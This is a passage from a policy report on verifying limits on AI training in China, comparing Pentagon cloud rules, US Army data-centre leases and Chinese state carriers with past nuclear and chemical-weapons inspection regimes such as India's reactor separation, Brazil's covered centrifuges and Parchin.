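### What a place on the Pentagon's list proves

All three carriers were on the January 2025 version of the Pentagon's 1260H list, alongside Huawei and Tencent. Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 requires the Defense Department to list "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The list had 134 entities in January 2025 and 188 after an update in June 2026.

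A company can qualify in two main ways. The first is that the PLA, or another body under the Central Military Commission, owns or controls it, or that it acts as their agent. The second is that it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry, which Congress defined very broadly. Contributors include companies that:

- have an affiliation with MIIT, the industry ministry
- receive state help through military science programmes
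- operate in a military-civil fusion zone
- advertise on a military procurement platform

MIIT regulates telecoms, so the carriers could arguably meet the second test even if they have never had a PLA tenant. The published list gives names without reasons, so readers can't tell which test the Pentagon applied to the carriers. Neither test refers to a building. A listing is therefore poor evidence about a data hall, even when the Pentagon has applied the law correctly.

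In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from investing in companies on an older list, which the Pentagon had Identified as military under a 1999 law. The three carriers were among them. The New York Stock Exchange announced that it would delist the carriers, reversed that decision, and then reinstated it within days. Trading stopped in January 2021, and the exchange later rejected the carriers' appeals.

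Courts have since reviewed the evidence behind some listings, though none of these cases concerned a carrier. Xiaomi, a phone maker, challenged its place on the older list, and in March 2021 a federal judge in Washington suspended its designation. The Pentagon had relied on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese state, and the judge found this evidence far too weak. The government soon agreed to remove the company.

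The broader 1260H test has been easier to defend in court. In July 2025 another judge in Washington upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In September he upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, although he rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments, including the claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company. He found that DJI still qualified because it had received state recognition that came with benefits and its drones had real military uses, even though the company had a policy against military use. Both companies appealed.

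A judge in such a case asks whether the Pentagon had substantial evidence for its finding under the statute, which is a lower standard than proving the finding right. The DJI ruling also shows how broadly "military" can be interpreted in this law. Accelerators have obvious military uses too, so a similar argument might apply to many companies that own them.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telecom companies in the United States, acted against the carriers on different grounds. It refused China Mobile's application in 2019 and revoked the licences of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022. Appeals courts upheld both revocations. The FCC's main worry was that the Chinese government could make the companies spy on American communications or disrupt them. This judgment about who controls the carriers supports the point that Beijing could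 order one to take a military tenant, but it is not evidence that Beijing has done so.

In the China Telecom case, American agencies complained that the company's subsidiary had made inaccurate statements about where it stored its American customer records. This matters for inspections because a government aware of the complaint is unlikely to accept a carrier's word about where a computing job ran.

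China rejects the listings. In January 2021 its securities regulator called the investment ban political and said it ignored the companies' actual circumstances. The foreign ministry regularly accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese firms. Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Like the listings, these denials concern whole companies. Beijing could be right that China Telecom is an ordinary phone company even if an army institute rents one of its halls.

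### From a company to a hall

Suppose a carrier has 300 data halls and PLA units rent six of them. These numbers are invented, since nobody outside China knows the real ones. A procurement study might well prove that the carrier serves the PLA, but a hall that an inspector picked at random would have only a 2% chance of having a military tenant.

Now the inspector reaches a locked hall with isolated machines and a tenant that the manager won't name. Suppose that this describes 90% of the PLA's halls and 20% of the rest, because banks, police forces and ministries also want privacy. The carrier would then have about 5 such halls with a PLA tenant and 59 without:

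5.4 ÷ (5.4 + 58.8) ≈ 8%

The locked door makes a military tenant four times as likely, but the chance is still only one in twelve. This result depends heavily on the assumed number of PLA halls. If there were 60 instead of six, the chance would be over 50%.

Negotiators could leave many civilian sites uninspected if they accepted evidence about a company as grounds for exempting its sites. An exemption for every listed company would cover all 300 halls to protect six. It would probably also cover Huawei's and Tencent's data centres, and the American government would in effect decide which Chinese sites escaped inspection each time it updated its list. If the test were a PLA contract instead, China could widen the exemption at will by awarding a small contract to each company whose sites it wanted to keep inspectors out of.

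The carrier has better evidence about a hall, including the lease that names the tenant, bills for the tenant's power use, and a log of who enters. China could show inspectors these documents for the halls it calls civilian and withhold them for the exempt area, without admitting anything about the rest of the company. Inspectors would need to check the documents, because a PLA unit may rent through someone else. The unit that wanted 10 million core-hours in 2024 was looking for such a supplier, and the lease would have been in the supplier's name.

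## Commercial clouds that serve the Pentagon, as a comparison

The American armed forces also rent computers from companies that serve banks and video platforms. The Pentagon publishes many of its rules for these rentals, including where military work may share a building, a machine or a technician with civilian work. China publishes much less, so the American rules are useful for judging whether one company can keep the two kinds of work apart.

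### Who supplies the Pentagon

In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that the contract would give military staff access to unclassified, secret and top-secret data. The four companies can be paid up to $9 billion in total, but the Pentagon guaranteed each of them only $100,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. The Pentagon had awarded an earlier contract to Microsoft alone, but cancelled it after a long legal fight with Amazon.

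In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks (The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). It later added Oracle (Financial Express, *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*), so the eight companies now include all four cloud contractors. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computers that run the models, so the Pentagon doesn't have to build new ones (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*).

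More than 1.3 million defence staff used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, in its first five months. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But a million users don't necessarily need many accelerators. One official said he could not build agents on the portal and got far more done with Claude at home (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

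### What each impact level requires

The Pentagon sorts cloud work into "impact levels" based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a leak or failure could do. Its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sets the rules for four of these levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Level | Data | Who may share the hardware | Connection for military users |
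|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and some low-risk unclassified data | Anyone | Internet |
| 4 | Sensitive unclassified data, including data that directly supports military operations | Government customers, their contractors and sometimes other companies | Private link to the military's unclassified network |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems | Federal tenants only, though DISA is reviewing this rule | Private link to the military's unclassified network |
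| 6 | Classified data up to Secret | Federal tenants only, on closed infrastructure | The military's Secret network |

Level 4 would cause an inspector the most trouble, because a job that directly supports a military operation can run on the same physical machine as another customer's, separated only by software. Most of the other customers would be government bodies or their contractors, but DISA can also approve services that have ordinary commercial customers. American rules therefore permit an arrangement very like the one in the fourth and fifth halls of the hypothetical Chinese data centre.

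DISA's guide is inconsistent about level 5. A general passage allows separation by software for levels 2, 4 and 5, but the specific rule for level 5 requires physical separation from non-federal tenants. The May 2026 agreements mention a level 7, which the guide does not define. Other Pentagon policies govern work above Secret.

None of the four levels requires a separate building. Below level 6, DISA doesn't count physical space as a factor in separation. At level 6, the hardware must be in a facility approved for classified work, which on a military base can be a secure room.

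DISA also treats Pentagon machines inside a commercial data centre as "virtually on-premises" if they meet certain conditions. The machines, and the tools that manage them, must serve only the Pentagon or its approved community. They must be in a cage, a room or at least locked cabinets. An automatic system must record everyone who enters or leaves, and the building's owner must film the outside of the space. DISA strongly recommends that the Pentagon put its own cameras inside.

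This is close to a specification for the closed sixth hall. An inspector could also use the entry log and the outside cameras, which might show whether anyone had moved equipment in or out between visits. But an army would have good reason to withhold the log, because it would also name the people who work there.

### One Secret job, from contract to machine

Suppose a naval intelligence unit wants an AI model to search Secret reports about shipping. The programme manager must put the work at level 6, so it can't run on the machines that civilian customers use. She could order a service through the joint cloud contract, but not every Microsoft or Amazon product would be available, because DISA approves cloud services individually. Its approval of one service does not cover the company's other services or the building that houses it.

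The company runs the job on infrastructure set aside for federal customers. Storage, processing and management all take place inside a closed system, which the unit reaches over the military's Secret network. The technicians who run the machines must be US citizens with clearances, and cleaners need a background check or an escort. DISA's rules for closed systems on military premises forbid the company to reuse an old disk in a system with a lower classification.

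Inside that system, the unit's job may still share a machine with another agency's Secret job, because DISA accepts software separation between federal tenants. DISA expects the infrastructure at level 6 to be "an exact or close copy" of what the company sells commercially. An inspector who had tested the commercial version could therefore use a closed room's power draw to make a fair estimate of its computing capacity, provided the company had installed the same machines there.

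Military and civilian customers still share the company and the model. OpenAI trains its models for the general public before anyone copies them onto a Secret network. The Pentagon also wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). If a company trained such a version of its model on its ordinary clusters, it would be doing military work there before the rules for level 6 applied. China's physical isolation rule leaves the same gap.

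DISA's guide sets out requirements but doesn't show whether every provider meets them. DISA wrote it to protect Pentagon data from other customers and foreign spies, so a company could follow every rule and still be unable to convince a foreign inspector that no military work ran in the rest of the building.

### Commercial data centres on army land

The US Army is inviting companies to build commercial data centres on its bases. In March 2026 it chose two developers to negotiate with (Jamison, 2026, *Army Selects Carlyle, CyrusOne for Hyperscale Data Center Projects on Military Installations*). Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company, on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

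An Army spokesperson described the terms of the 50-year leases to Truthout for *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. The developers would pay for the buildings and run them, and would give the Army computing instead of cash rent. They could sell any leftover capacity to commercial customers, so the same operator could serve the Army and private companies from one site behind a military fence.

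In November the Army offered land on nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. The leases would run for 25 years, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The Army won't consider a data centre without a power plant, according to the solicitation quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. A developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. The power plant would serve a military purpose even if all the data centre's customers were civilian.

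These sites would make a blanket exemption for military bases very generous. Truthout, citing a local news outlet, puts the Fort Bliss project at three gigawatts, slightly more than the 2.9 gigawatts that all of China Unicom's racks could draw. If each accelerator needed about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the full site could power:

3 × 10^9 watts ÷ 1,500 watts = 2 million accelerators

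At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half hours. The Army has not published the size of its share, but a tenth of the site could finish the same run in about a day and a half. Linking that many chips would be difficult, and the site is not due to open until 2027, but the calculation shows why inspectors couldn't exclude military bases.

The plans also conflict with the proposal to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. The Army's reasons for placing them near such facilities include spare land and secure power.

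### The two countries at each level

| Level | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Private companies serve both civilians and the Pentagon | State carriers serve civilians, and private firms win many PLA contracts |
| Site | The Army plans commercial data centres on its bases | Carriers' sites have many tenants, but public records name no hall with a PLA tenant |
| Hall | Published rules cover cages, rooms and cabinets | Carriers rent out space, and many secrecy standards are not public |
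| Cluster | Level 6 needs dedicated hardware, while levels 2 and 4 can share | Strict secrecy rules put state secrets on isolated machines, while other military work can share |
| Workload | Software may be all that separates a level 4 job from a civilian one | Unclassified PLA jobs could run on accelerators that carriers rent by the hour |
| Staff | Citizenship rules and background checks, which get stricter at higher levels | Some carrier employees also belong to militia units |
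| Wartime | The government can put defence orders first, and approved clouds must work without the internet | The government can requisition property and control networks |

One DISA rule in the last American entry resembles Chinese mobilisation planning. Before approving a service for level 4 or 5, DISA checks that the service would keep working if the Pentagon cut itself off from the internet during a conflict. The rule affects how commercial providers design their services in peacetime, much as China's defence requirements can affect how builders design ports.

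The two countries look most alike at the cluster and workload levels. Both tell their armed forces to put secrets on separate machines, and neither rules out less sensitive military work on shared ones. They differ most at the company level.

### Whether a company can refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far an American company can resist. It was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, so it did not object to military work as such. But it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in their military work.

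Anthropic sued in two courts over being designated a supply chain risk, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In August a California judge set aside a designation under one law, finding that the law did not cover a supplier enforcing contract terms in good faith. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another law by two votes to one. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motive didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling doesn't bar the company's products from the rest of the federal government.

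The government therefore penalized Anthropic heavily for refusing, but neither ruling required the company to do the work. Vincent reports that by September the Pentagon had instead completed about 90% of its switch to competitors' models on its classified systems.

### Different in kind or only in degree

The argument that Chinese fusion is different in kind rests mainly on this power to refuse. The PLA's request for a hall could reach a carrier as an order from its owner, and the Communist Party appoints the carrier's leaders. A chairman who publicly refused and took the defence ministry to court would risk at least his career. Fusion is also national policy in China, whereas the Pentagon mostly has to buy what it wants. Outsiders can also find out more in the United States, where The Intercept, a news organisation, obtained the records on OpenAI by suing the government.

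Those who see only a difference of degree between the two countries can point to the Pentagon's purchases. The ceilings on its four AI contracts of July 2025 add up to $800 million, while CSET found about $535 million in priced PLA contract notices for AI over two years. These figures don't show which military buys more, because a ceiling is not spending and the PLA keeps many purchases secret. They can also note that the president can require private companies to put defence orders first, that the Army is leasing land for data centres in exchange for computing, and that the government punished a leading laboratory for its contract terms. A Chinese official could fairly ask why Amazon's data centres should count as civilian if China Telecom's do not.

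Both arguments are about more than inspection, and the difference in kind matters to an inspector only at some levels. It affects how far she can trust a company's statements, because a Chinese carrier has less freedom to contradict its government, and how quickly a civilian hall could become a military one. But state ownership doesn't change what a locked cage hides or how many accelerators fit inside it. A private American company could conceal a job for the Pentagon with much the same equipment.

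### What Washington would keep closed

The American arrangements are strong evidence that one company can technically separate military from civilian computing. Cloud companies sell the Pentagon closed systems that closely resemble their commercial ones, and their technicians already follow different rules in different rooms. China's carriers also rent out locked rooms and isolated machines, so they could probably do the same if Beijing wanted them to, though proving the separation to a rival country would be harder.

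An agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would presumably let Chinese inspectors into American ones, but DISA's rules would bar them from systems that hold the Pentagon's sensitive data. At levels 4 and 5, no foreign person may have access to these systems, and at level 6 only US citizens may. A Chinese inspector could not log in to a shared level 4 cluster even to check a hospital's job, because the same machines might hold military data.

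Washington would therefore want exemptions, as it did when it excluded activities of national security significance from its nuclear safeguards agreement. An exemption for level 6 rooms might cover a few closed halls, but one for every machine approved for level 4 could remove much of the commercial cloud from inspection. Google's ordinary cloud brand, for example, is approved for levels 2, 4 and 5, although Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* requires military customers to use a special set of controls.

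If the United States exempted from inspection any shared machine that might hold military data, China would expect the same terms, and a Chinese carrier could then keep inspectors out of all its clusters by putting one PLA job on each. Washington would do better to move its level 4 work onto separate machines at declared sites. This would cost more, but Washington could then ask China to do the same.

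## How past inspections handled sites with military work

Inspectors at chemical plants, nuclear reactors and an Iranian military base have had to work around military secrets. Negotiators have handled this in four ways: listing the civilian sites, separating the civilian and military parts of a mixed programme, covering secret equipment, and taking a sample without a full search. Each method relied on something that stayed in place until inspectors could reach it. Accelerators and power supplies mostly stay in place but computing jobs don't, so these methods are better suited to limiting how much computing a site can do than to showing who uses it.

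### A list that the state writes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, have no such duty. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare their competitors. In 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American nuclear sites to inspection, except those of direct national security significance. The other four powers also made offers.

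Under these "voluntary offers", a state gives the IAEA a list of sites and the agency chooses which to inspect. It chooses few because it prefers to spend its money in countries where building a bomb would break the treaty. At a chosen plant, inspectors check records, measure material, and install seals and cameras. They never inspect the weapons complex, and the state can take sites off the list.

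China's agreement took effect in 1989. The sites the IAEA has chosen there include a power reactor at Qinshan, a research reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges.

These inspections provide only narrow assurance. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's conclusion for the five powers that material in selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards". China could meet that standard while making warheads at its other sites, as the treaty allows. Johnson wanted to share the burden of inspections more fairly, and a selective list was enough for that.

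A list of sites that China could shorten would not be good enough for a limit on training runs, because a forbidden run could take place at an unlisted site. The list would still have one use if China had to announce that it was withdrawing a hall, because the United States would learn that the hall's use might have changed. But a military job could be running there long before China gave notice.

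Beijing may nevertheless find a voluntary list easiest to accept. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that nobody should pursue a single verification template for all treaties. The ministry was writing about nuclear weapons and might be more relaxed about data centres.

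Weak inspection systems can also lead to stronger ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had weaker predecessors. International inspections began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

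Even a compulsory list of sites can be incomplete. Baker reports that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In Syria, for example, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007 that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. According to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026), Syria offered access to the site in June 2025, after the Assad government had fallen.

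International inspectors said that Syria's original list of chemical weapons sites was neither accurate nor complete, but Syria did not correct it until years later, after a change of government. The new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites on 15 June 2026, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Two weeks later, 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

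Inspectors would need an inventory of accelerators as well as a list of buildings. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers 24 IAEA tools and the possible AI counterpart to each. Under one of these tools, a plant must submit an itemised list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and exact location of each item. The AI counterpart would be a confidential report of a data centre's chips, servers, network hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hardly feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

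Such a report would also be harder to check than a nuclear one. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Factories make accelerators in very large numbers, and a hidden one gives off only heat. Inspectors would probably have to start from the chipmakers' production records to check whether China's inventory was complete.

### A line through India's reactors

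India tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its power stations and its weapons programme shared sites, staff and fuel. The United States wanted to resume nuclear trade with India but needed some assurance that the trade would not help India make bombs. In 2006 India published a plan to classify 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, as civilian and place them under permanent IAEA inspection.

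India kept the other eight reactors outside inspection, along with its breeder reactors (which produce more plutonium than they consume), its enrichment plant and the reactors that had made plutonium for its weapons. Inspectors can account for the fuel at the civilian reactors but learn nothing about the uninspected sites. In its conclusions for 2024, the IAEA said that the inspected items in India had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but it said nothing about the country's nuclear programme as a whole.

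The figure of 14 reactors slightly overstates what the plan added, because India had already agreed to inspections at six of them. Critics worried more about the facilities that remained closed to inspectors. The physicists Alexander Glaser and M. V. Ramana calculated in 2007 that one of these, a breeder reactor then under construction, could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 28 bombs at five kilograms each.

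Critics also pointed out that India was short of uranium. If it could import fuel for the civilian reactors, it could keep more of its own uranium for weapons without moving anything from the civilian program to the military one. Supporters replied that eight more reactors under permanent inspection were better than none.

The uranium argument applies to AI almost unchanged. China could fill its inspected halls with imported accelerators and send the Chinese-made ones to the PLA. Inspectors could confirm that every inspected hall was civilian even as the agreement made it easier to equip military ones. Limiting the country's total computing would prevent this, which separating civilian and military sites would not do.

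India also decided for itself which facilities to list as civilian. Under one of its rules, a facility that did no military work could stay off the civilian list if it stood inside a larger complex of strategic importance. If the same rule applied to data centres, one PLA hall could exempt an entire campus from inspection. An agreement on AI would have to define the exempt area by its own walls and cables rather than by the complex around it.

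The line between civilian and military use also lasts longer at a reactor than at a computing cluster. Someone who wanted to use a civilian reactor for weapons would have to move intensely radioactive fuel past the seals and cameras. An operator can switch a cluster from civilian to military users in minutes without taking anything out of the building.

The reprocessing plant at Tarapur, which recovers plutonium from used fuel, is much closer to a shared cluster. India offered inspections there in "campaign" mode, meaning that inspectors would attend only while the plant handled fuel from inspected reactors. This is tolerable for plutonium because inspectors can measure what enters and leaves during each campaign. If inspectors attended a shared cluster only during civilian jobs, they could check only those jobs, and a cheat would run the forbidden training while the army was using the cluster.

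### What a host may cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. Most but not all declared industrial sites are eligible for a visit, according to guidance from DESNZ, Britain's energy department. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) says inspectors also regularly visit declared military sites.

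A chemical company's secrets are mostly its recipes, processes and customers. Inspectors look at equipment and records, and can test for banned chemicals without learning how the company makes its products. They leave fairly confident that the plant matches its declaration. These routine visits are a good precedent for inspecting the bank's machines in the first hall of the hypothetical data centre, but they show little about the sixth hall.

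The convention also allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the rules. Nobody from the accusing or the accused country may join the team. The accuser can ask to send an observer, who sees only what the host allows. Members also review the name, nationality and professional background of every proposed inspector in advance, under the *General Rules of Verification* on the same website. These rules reduce the fear that an inspector is a rival's spy, although an international inspector could still pass on what she sees.

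At the site, the team and the host negotiate managed access. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of the buildings
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

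A host that withholds anything must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation. For instance, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use its right to protect national security to hide a violation. The team's report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, so a failure to cooperate is at least recorded.

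Under random selective access, inspectors choose which buildings to enter. The method works better the more space the forbidden work takes up. If one building out of 20 hides a weapons laboratory and inspectors may enter any five, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If the work occupies four buildings, the chance of finding at least one is about 72%. This is encouraging for inspections of AI sites, since a very large training run needs many racks at once. But opening a rack would not show what the accelerators inside were computing.

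Logging off the computers is a worse fit for AI sites, because the screens and logs in a data centre may be the only evidence of what a job did. At a chemical plant, traces of a nerve agent stay on the pipes even when the computers are off. The restriction on samples is more promising, because it limits an instrument to one agreed test, which shows inspectors whether a banned chemical is present and nothing else about the mixture. AI inspectors would need an instrument that could do the same for a training run.

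### Five days' warning

The timetable is also far too slow for computing. At an undeclared site, the host's deadlines run from the moment the inspectors land:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before landing | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host must have started recording the vehicles that leave |
| 24 hours | It must have accepted the proposed perimeter or suggested another |
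| 36 hours | It must have brought the team to a perimeter |
| 108 hours | It must have let the team inside |

The host can have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. At most declared sites, the team gets in within about 27 hours of landing. Either delay would give an operator ample time to stop a training run and send a saved copy elsewhere, which could take about 19 minutes on a fast line. An engineer could also carry a model's weights out on a disk in her pocket, because inspectors may search vehicles leaving the site, except personal cars, but not people.

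Removing hardware would be harder, but possible. Two thousand accelerators fill 250 servers, at eight per server. The host has at least 24 hours before it must start recording the traffic, so a crew would have to load one server about every six minutes. The crew would leave behind empty racks, heavy power cables and a cooling system much too large for whatever remained. These would justify suspicion but wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the agreement.

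Nobody knows how these rules would work at a real military site. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. The organisation trains for them, and in May 2025 thirteen inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents. But 51 members had not met the convention's requirement to name an airport or other point of entry for inspection teams, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies.

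*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack at Douma. States have preferred improvised missions to such inspections, and the OPCW has sent these missions to Syria and several other countries.

The organisation can't start an investigation by itself, as its leadership reminded members in October 2025. A government has to make the accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to when a great power backs the suspect. They would presumably be even more reluctant to accuse China, which is itself a great power.

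### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil built an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges its navy had developed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The plant was meant to make fuel for power stations, but similar centrifuges can make material for a bomb. In 2004 Brazil put up panels to hide the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, saying it had to protect an original design. Some outsiders suspected that Brazil wanted to hide where the design came from.

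The two sides reached a compromise later that year. The centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors could see more of the pipes and valves around them. They could also measure the uranium that entered and left.

Those measurements are powerful because uranium doesn't disappear. Suppose that 100 kilograms of natural uranium, with 0.711% uranium-235, enter the plant. It produces fuel at 4% and leaves waste at 0.3%. The amount of fuel must be:

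100 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) ≈ 11.1 kilograms

The other 88.9 kilograms are waste. If Brazil can show inspectors only nine kilograms of fuel, about two are missing. Inspectors can work this out without seeing a centrifuge, but they need to see the pipes, because otherwise someone could feed in undeclared uranium and remove the product without it entering the accounts.

The compromise gave good assurance about the declared uranium but less about how quickly Brazil could make bomb material if it expelled the inspectors, because the panels hid the size of the centrifuges and perhaps their performance.

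Electricity is the closest thing in a data centre to the uranium supply. A hall whose supply can't exceed 300 kilowatts can run about 200 accelerators, at the 1.5 kilowatts each assumed for Fort Bliss. Inspectors could check the power cables without uncovering the machines. They would have to repeat the estimate whenever chips became more efficient, and look for generators or hidden lines as they look for hidden pipes at Resende.

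But the comparison fails when inspectors look at what each site produces. A centrifuge changes uranium in a way they can measure, and bomb material differs from reactor fuel. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, whether it has trained a medical model or a weapon. Inspectors could therefore use a meter beside covered equipment to check a limit on a site's size, but not a ban on military work.

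Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, a military use of nuclear material that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that Brazil is discussing a special procedure with the IAEA, Argentina and the two countries' joint nuclear inspectorate. The procedure is meant to protect secrets about the reactor while letting the IAEA keep checking that nobody diverts the fuel to weapons. An exempt area inside an inspected site poses a very similar problem, but the talks have not yet produced a procedure to copy.

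Australia is having similar talks about the submarines it will get from the United States and Britain. China has strongly criticised that plan, and the summary of a workshop it hosted in April 2025 says the plan could affect the "credibility, consistency, and universality" of nuclear inspections. American negotiators would surely quote this if China asked for a generous exemption for PLA computing.

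### Samples from Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. The IAEA suspected that Iran had used a chamber in one building there for experiments related to nuclear weapons. Inspectors had visited other buildings at Parchin in 2005 and found nothing relevant. When they asked to visit the building with the chamber in early 2012, Iran refused. Satellite images then showed demolition, earth-moving and new asphalt around it.

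In July 2015, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on a roadmap for settling questions about Iran's past work. The Security Council resolution on the wider nuclear deal mentions the roadmap (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A separate arrangement for the military site at Parchin stayed confidential. That September, Iranian technicians wiped surfaces in a building there to collect dust samples while the IAEA monitored them with cameras. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, also visited the building and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation.

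Critics in the US Congress said that Iran was inspecting itself. Amano replied that the agency could vouch for the samples. Both had a point, since cameras can show that a technician took a sample from the right wall but can't recover evidence from a wall that someone has already replaced.

Iran said that it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but in December 2015 the IAEA reported that its evidence did not support this. The samples contained two particles of what appeared to be processed uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The agency added that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined inspectors' ability to verify what had happened there. The IAEA's board closed the investigation that month, although the building's past use remained partly unresolved.

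Even this limited success was possible only because uranium particles can survive years of cleaning and renovation. A training run leaves no similar residue. It may leave logs, saved files and electricity bills, but the host controls these records and can change them. Inspectors who had to wait three and a half years to sample a data hall should expect to find nothing.

The division of labour at Parchin could still be useful. A carrier's own technician could take a camera into the exempt area and film the serial numbers on racks that the inspectors picked, so no foreigner would go inside. Inspectors would need to choose the racks at the last moment and confirm that the video was live and from the right room. This might work well for counting accelerators, and it would reveal less than a visit.

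A state can also end inspectors' access. In September 2025, after attacks on its nuclear facilities that year, Iran agreed with the IAEA on practical steps for inspections. It declared the agreement void in November, when the agency's board passed a resolution critical of Iran, according to Hiroshima Prefecture. If an AI agreement collapsed in the same way, the inspectors' count of accelerators would be out of date as soon as the next delivery arrived.

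### Who asks, and who stands at the gate

These five cases could be unusual. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a wider sample, a database of 99 verification mechanisms that belongs to the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Several teams analysed the database at a two-day event in April 2026, so their findings come from fairly quick work. The findings describe what treaties provide for, which may differ from what inspectors managed to do.

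*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, such as the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically, using weights the researchers chose. The START I treaty on long-range missiles scores highest, at 58.69, while the Iran deal scores 48.82 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82.

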